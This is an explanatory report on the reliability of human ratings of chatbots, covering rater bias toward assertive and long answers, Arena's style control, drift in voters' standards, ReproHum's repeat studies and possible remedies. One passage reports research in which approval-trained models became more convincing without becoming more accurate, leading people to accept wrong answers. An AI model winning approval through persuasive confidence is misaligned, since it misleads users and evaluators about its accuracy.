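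| Instruction to the model | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. At 60 pence per pair of answers and median earnings of more than £13 an hour, though, a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

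The researchers' own figures are imprecise. They correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also expected a particular result. The study is good evidence that raters question confident answers less, but weak evidence that these answers contain more errors. Complex language made little difference to what raters found.

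A bad impression of one quality can lower people's ratings of another, which psychologists call the halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although their facts should have been about as accurate as those in other answers.

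Asking only for an overall score doesn't avoid these problems. A factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. Overall scores also followed errors more closely when people were asked to look for errors first.

Wen and colleagues found a related effect in 2024. After they trained a model on human approval, people with a few minutes per question accepted its wrong answers more often, although the model had not become more accurate. Hosking and colleagues had suspected that such training makes models sound more assertive, because Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, since the two models differ in many other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

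### Length, formatting and Arena's adjustment

Raters in the same study preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. PRISM's participants also gave longer replies higher scores. A developer could therefore raise its model's position on a public leaderboard by making the model wordier.

In August 2024, Arena's researchers introduced *style control*, which adds the style of the two replies to the Bradley-Terry model. With one style feature, it looks like this:

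log-odds that A wins = score A − score B + γ × style difference

The style difference for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), and γ is the estimated effect of length on votes. If A's reply has 300 words and B's has 100, the difference is 0.5. If γ were 0.4, A would then win an otherwise even contest 55 percent of the time. Arena also adjusted for headings, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

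The main objection to adjusting for style is that style can be part of what makes an answer good. A visitor who asks when six branches open is better off with a list than a paragraph, and an answer may be longer because it mentions the holiday closures. Arena didn't assign lengths at random, so its model can't separate the effect of padding from that of useful detail. If longer replies tend to contain more useful facts, the adjustment removes some of the credit for those facts. A cleaner experiment would randomly show people short and long versions of the same content.

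Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the reader can change the chatbot's style. If the library will use the chatbot as it comes, the unadjusted votes are more relevant because visitors will get its real style. If the library plans to tell either chatbot to keep its answers short and plain, the adjusted ranking is probably the better guide.

### Voters who became harder to please

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but sometimes the users have changed instead. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed, either because the model was a dated version that its developer had promised not to change or because its weights were published.

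They then looked at how the votes on each pair of models changed over time. On average, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Stronger opponents can't explain this rise, since both models in a pair stay the same. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

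Across the whole site, voters rejected answers at about the same rate in August 2024 (20.6 percent) as in May 2023 (19.4 percent), even though the models had improved.

The researchers tested several other explanations by repeating the calculation on narrower sets of votes.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
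| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 points |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
| Votes between one change to Arena's page and the next | 1.03 points |

A changing mix of voters can't be the whole explanation, because the same voters became harsher. However, the data identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be an entire office. Answer length provides a check on whether developers had quietly changed how a supposedly fixed model runs. It stayed the same for only 8 of the 40 models tested, but the rise appeared among those 8 too.

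Harder prompts are the most serious remaining explanation. The data include labels for language, subject and difficulty, and adjusting for these barely changed the result. But the labels are crude, and the data don't include the prompts themselves. As people learn what chatbots can do, they may ask for more, which would make every voter reject every model more often. Chen and colleagues did look at prompts that many people had used and estimated a rise of 1.61 points a month, but there were too few of these votes to rule out no rise. Rising standards probably explain part of the drift, but we can't tell from the votes how much.

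The 1.71-point figure may also be a little high. The paper's month-by-month estimates give a total rise of 17.8 points over 15 months, or about 1.2 a month, and the few pairs with votes over at least six months rose by 1.1 a month. A rise of one to two points a month is a fair summary.

People's choices between two answers were steadier. Among voters who picked a winner, the share who chose the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. It had fallen by up to 9 points in 2023, when there were few votes, so the finding applies mainly to 2024.

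A leaderboard can still be affected if it counts "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen and colleagues do in their own ratings. For example, the stronger of two models might always win two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, while such votes fall from 70 to 56 percent of the total, about the drop seen in 2024. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's share of wins falls from 61.7 to 59.3 percent, and its rating lead shrinks from about 83 points to 66. The models then seem closer, although nobody's preference between them has changed.

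Drift in people's standards matters most when they judge different models at different times. Suppose visitors reject 15 percent of chatbot A's answers in January and 20 percent of chatbot B's in July, which makes B look worse. But if the July visitors also judge A's saved January answers and reject 25 percent of them, B is better by July's standards.

### How many studies can be repeated

ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in several countries, set out to repeat published human evaluations in language research. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project began with 177 papers that mentioned human evaluation and participants. The team removed 61 that had no new evaluation, or whose evaluation would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5 percent of the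 remaining 116 had published enough information to repeat the evaluation.

The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. Only 39 percent replied, and they supplied enough material for a closer look at just 20 papers. When researchers couldn't help, the most common reason was that the person who ran the study, usually a graduate student, had left and the files were gone.

A second paper by Belz, Thomson and colleagues, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), checked the 5 percent estimate on another 20 randomly chosen papers. One of the 20 had published both the texts that raters judged and the form they filled in. The number of participants was clear for only 14 of the 26 experiments in these papers, and whether raters received instructions was clear for only 3.

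The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. These included errors in scripts, mistakes in reporting and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running. Some were serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, and the team kept the papers anonymous, so readers can't judge the flaws for themselves. But the team found the flaws while working out how to repeat the experiments, not by looking for bad studies.

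### What the repeats found

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) give the latest results in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, reporting eight new repeat studies and combining results from 2023 to 2025. They compare scores using a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for the small number of studies. They call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. Of the 26 experiments in their combined table, 8 had good values, 13 medium and 5 poor.

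For most readers, a better test is whether the repeat ranks the systems in the same order. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports an earlier set of results from the project's laboratories. Together, the 22 repeats from 2024 and 2025 put 116 of 154 pairs of systems (75 percent) in the same order as the original studies. Guessing would match about half. The table shows how much the results varied.

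| What raters judged | Pairs in the same order, first repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| How informative a meeting summary is | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| How fully an explanation covers a fact-check | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps the meaning | 6 of 15 | none yet |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 1 of 3 | none yet |

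Some of the reversals matter little because the original scores were nearly tied. In one study, six systems scored between 4.90 and 5.42 on a seven-point scale, and 12 of the 15 pairs kept their order. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because it includes only studies whose authors replied and agreed to take part.

Scores can change in a repeat study while the finding stays the same. In one study, raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. Human-written ones averaged 4.95 out of 5, a new system's 4.71 and an older system's 4.08. One repeat gave 4.71, 4.52 and 4.17, and another gave 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. The raters in the second repeat were much stricter, but all three groups of raters ranked the three sources in the same order.

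The study of scientific definitions is more troubling because the large difference between systems disappeared when the study was repeated. Two raters looked for factual errors and could search the internet. In the original, both raters found an error in 16 percent of one system's definitions, 33 percent of another's and 67 percent of a third's. In the repeat, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent. Ratings from language models given the same task were closer to the original, but this is only weak support for the original because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

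Rerunning the analysis of the study of fact-check explanations also uncovered problems. Two laboratories recalculated the published scores from the original ratings, but neither obtained the published figures, and their results differed from each other.

Two studies can get different results even if both were done well. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, note that identical experiments can differ because they happened to use different raters or items. Changing one condition at a time can help researchers find the cause. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a comparison of how fluent generated texts were, then tried a broader group of raters, asked the same raters again later, and changed the definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task may have been ambiguous.

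Across 26 experiments, studies with more raters and fewer answer options tended to repeat better. Results also repeated better when raters chose between outputs than when they scored them one at a time, with an average variation of 16 compared with 23. This is partly because every win for one system is a loss for another when raters choose between them, so a strict group can't lower all the scores at once. The experiments differed in many ways, and several came from the same papers, so these patterns don't show how much any one change would help.

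### When a rater asks a chatbot

A repeat study could also get a different result because some of its raters used a language model to do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model, based on records of the workers' typing and a program trained to recognize machine-written text. The study was small, and summarizing is especially tempting to hand over to a model. In a later experiment, the same group estimated that about 30 percent had used one. Asking people not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut that figure by about half.

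These rates don't apply directly to people who press a button to choose between two answers. Asking a chatbot which answer is better may take longer than choosing one. But a rater who is paid the same for every item might ask a chatbot when the texts are long or difficult, and current models can operate a web browser and press the buttons.

Detecting chatbot-written text has serious limits. Suppose the library collects 1,000 written reasons and chatbots wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 125 reasons, 45 of them written by visitors, and miss 20 written by chatbots. Rejecting everyone it flags would be unfair to many honest visitors, especially if the detector often mistakes the careful prose of second-language speakers for a chatbot's.

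If raters only vote, they leave no text to check for signs of chatbot use. Very fast answers can suggest carelessness, but a person who consults a chatbot may be slow. Agreement doesn't show that raters answered on their own, because raters who use the same model tend to agree. The safest option for the library is to have visitors answer at the desk, on a tablet that runs nothing else.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

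The most direct evidence is for repeated anchor items. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 18 fixed models, 17 of which seemed to be getting worse. For each model, they measured the monthly drift on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The subtraction also removes any drift caused by harder prompts, as long as it affects all models equally. Reusing saved prompts with their saved answers would be a stricter test, because only the raters could change. The library could mix 30 old answers into every new study with little extra work.

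Releasing individual raters' judgments has also proved useful. The drift study was possible only because Arena had published individual votes with dates and a code for each voter. The two laboratories found the discrepancy in the fact-checking study because they had the original ratings. For some other studies, the project couldn't compare ratings item by item because the original ratings weren't available.

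Some raters favor whichever answer comes first. Shuffling the order of the answers spreads that advantage evenly over the models, though it doesn't remove the raters' bias. Elangovan and colleagues recommend also changing which model is called "A", so that raters don't start judging answers by their letter. Belz and colleagues sometimes couldn't find out whether a study had shuffled the answers, even after writing to its authors.

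ReproHum uses the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which records details such as the number of raters, their training and the possible answers. Missing details prevented most repeat studies, so filling in the sheet should make more of them possible. It doesn't guarantee matching results, since the laboratories used the sheets and still got conflicting ones. Someone also has to read the scripts to find errors in them, because the sheet won't reveal those.

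In *preregistration*, researchers publish their question, sample size and analysis before collecting data. This would stop the library from counting both questions and votes and then reporting whichever count it prefers. Similarly, ReproHum's laboratories filled in the datasheet and listed the results they would compare before they began. But they all followed the same rules, so the project can't show how much difference planning ahead makes.

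The ConSiDERS checklist by Elangovan and colleagues covers whether an evaluation is consistent, uses suitable scoring criteria, has test items that can tell good models apart, accounts for raters' psychology, considers safety and bias, and is practical on a large scale. The advice draws on earlier research, but it comes from a position paper that does not test whether teams that follow the checklist get more reliable results. One of its suggestions is easy enough to try anyway. Before the main study, a few experts separately judge the same items using the draft instructions, and if they disagree a lot, the researchers revise the instructions.

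Belz and colleagues recommend testing whether a new method gives the same results when repeated before relying on it. The library could try its questionnaire on 20 visitors one week and another 20 the next. That's too few people to base the choice of chatbot on, but if one group presses "both bad" three times as often as the other, the library should find out why before paying for the full study.
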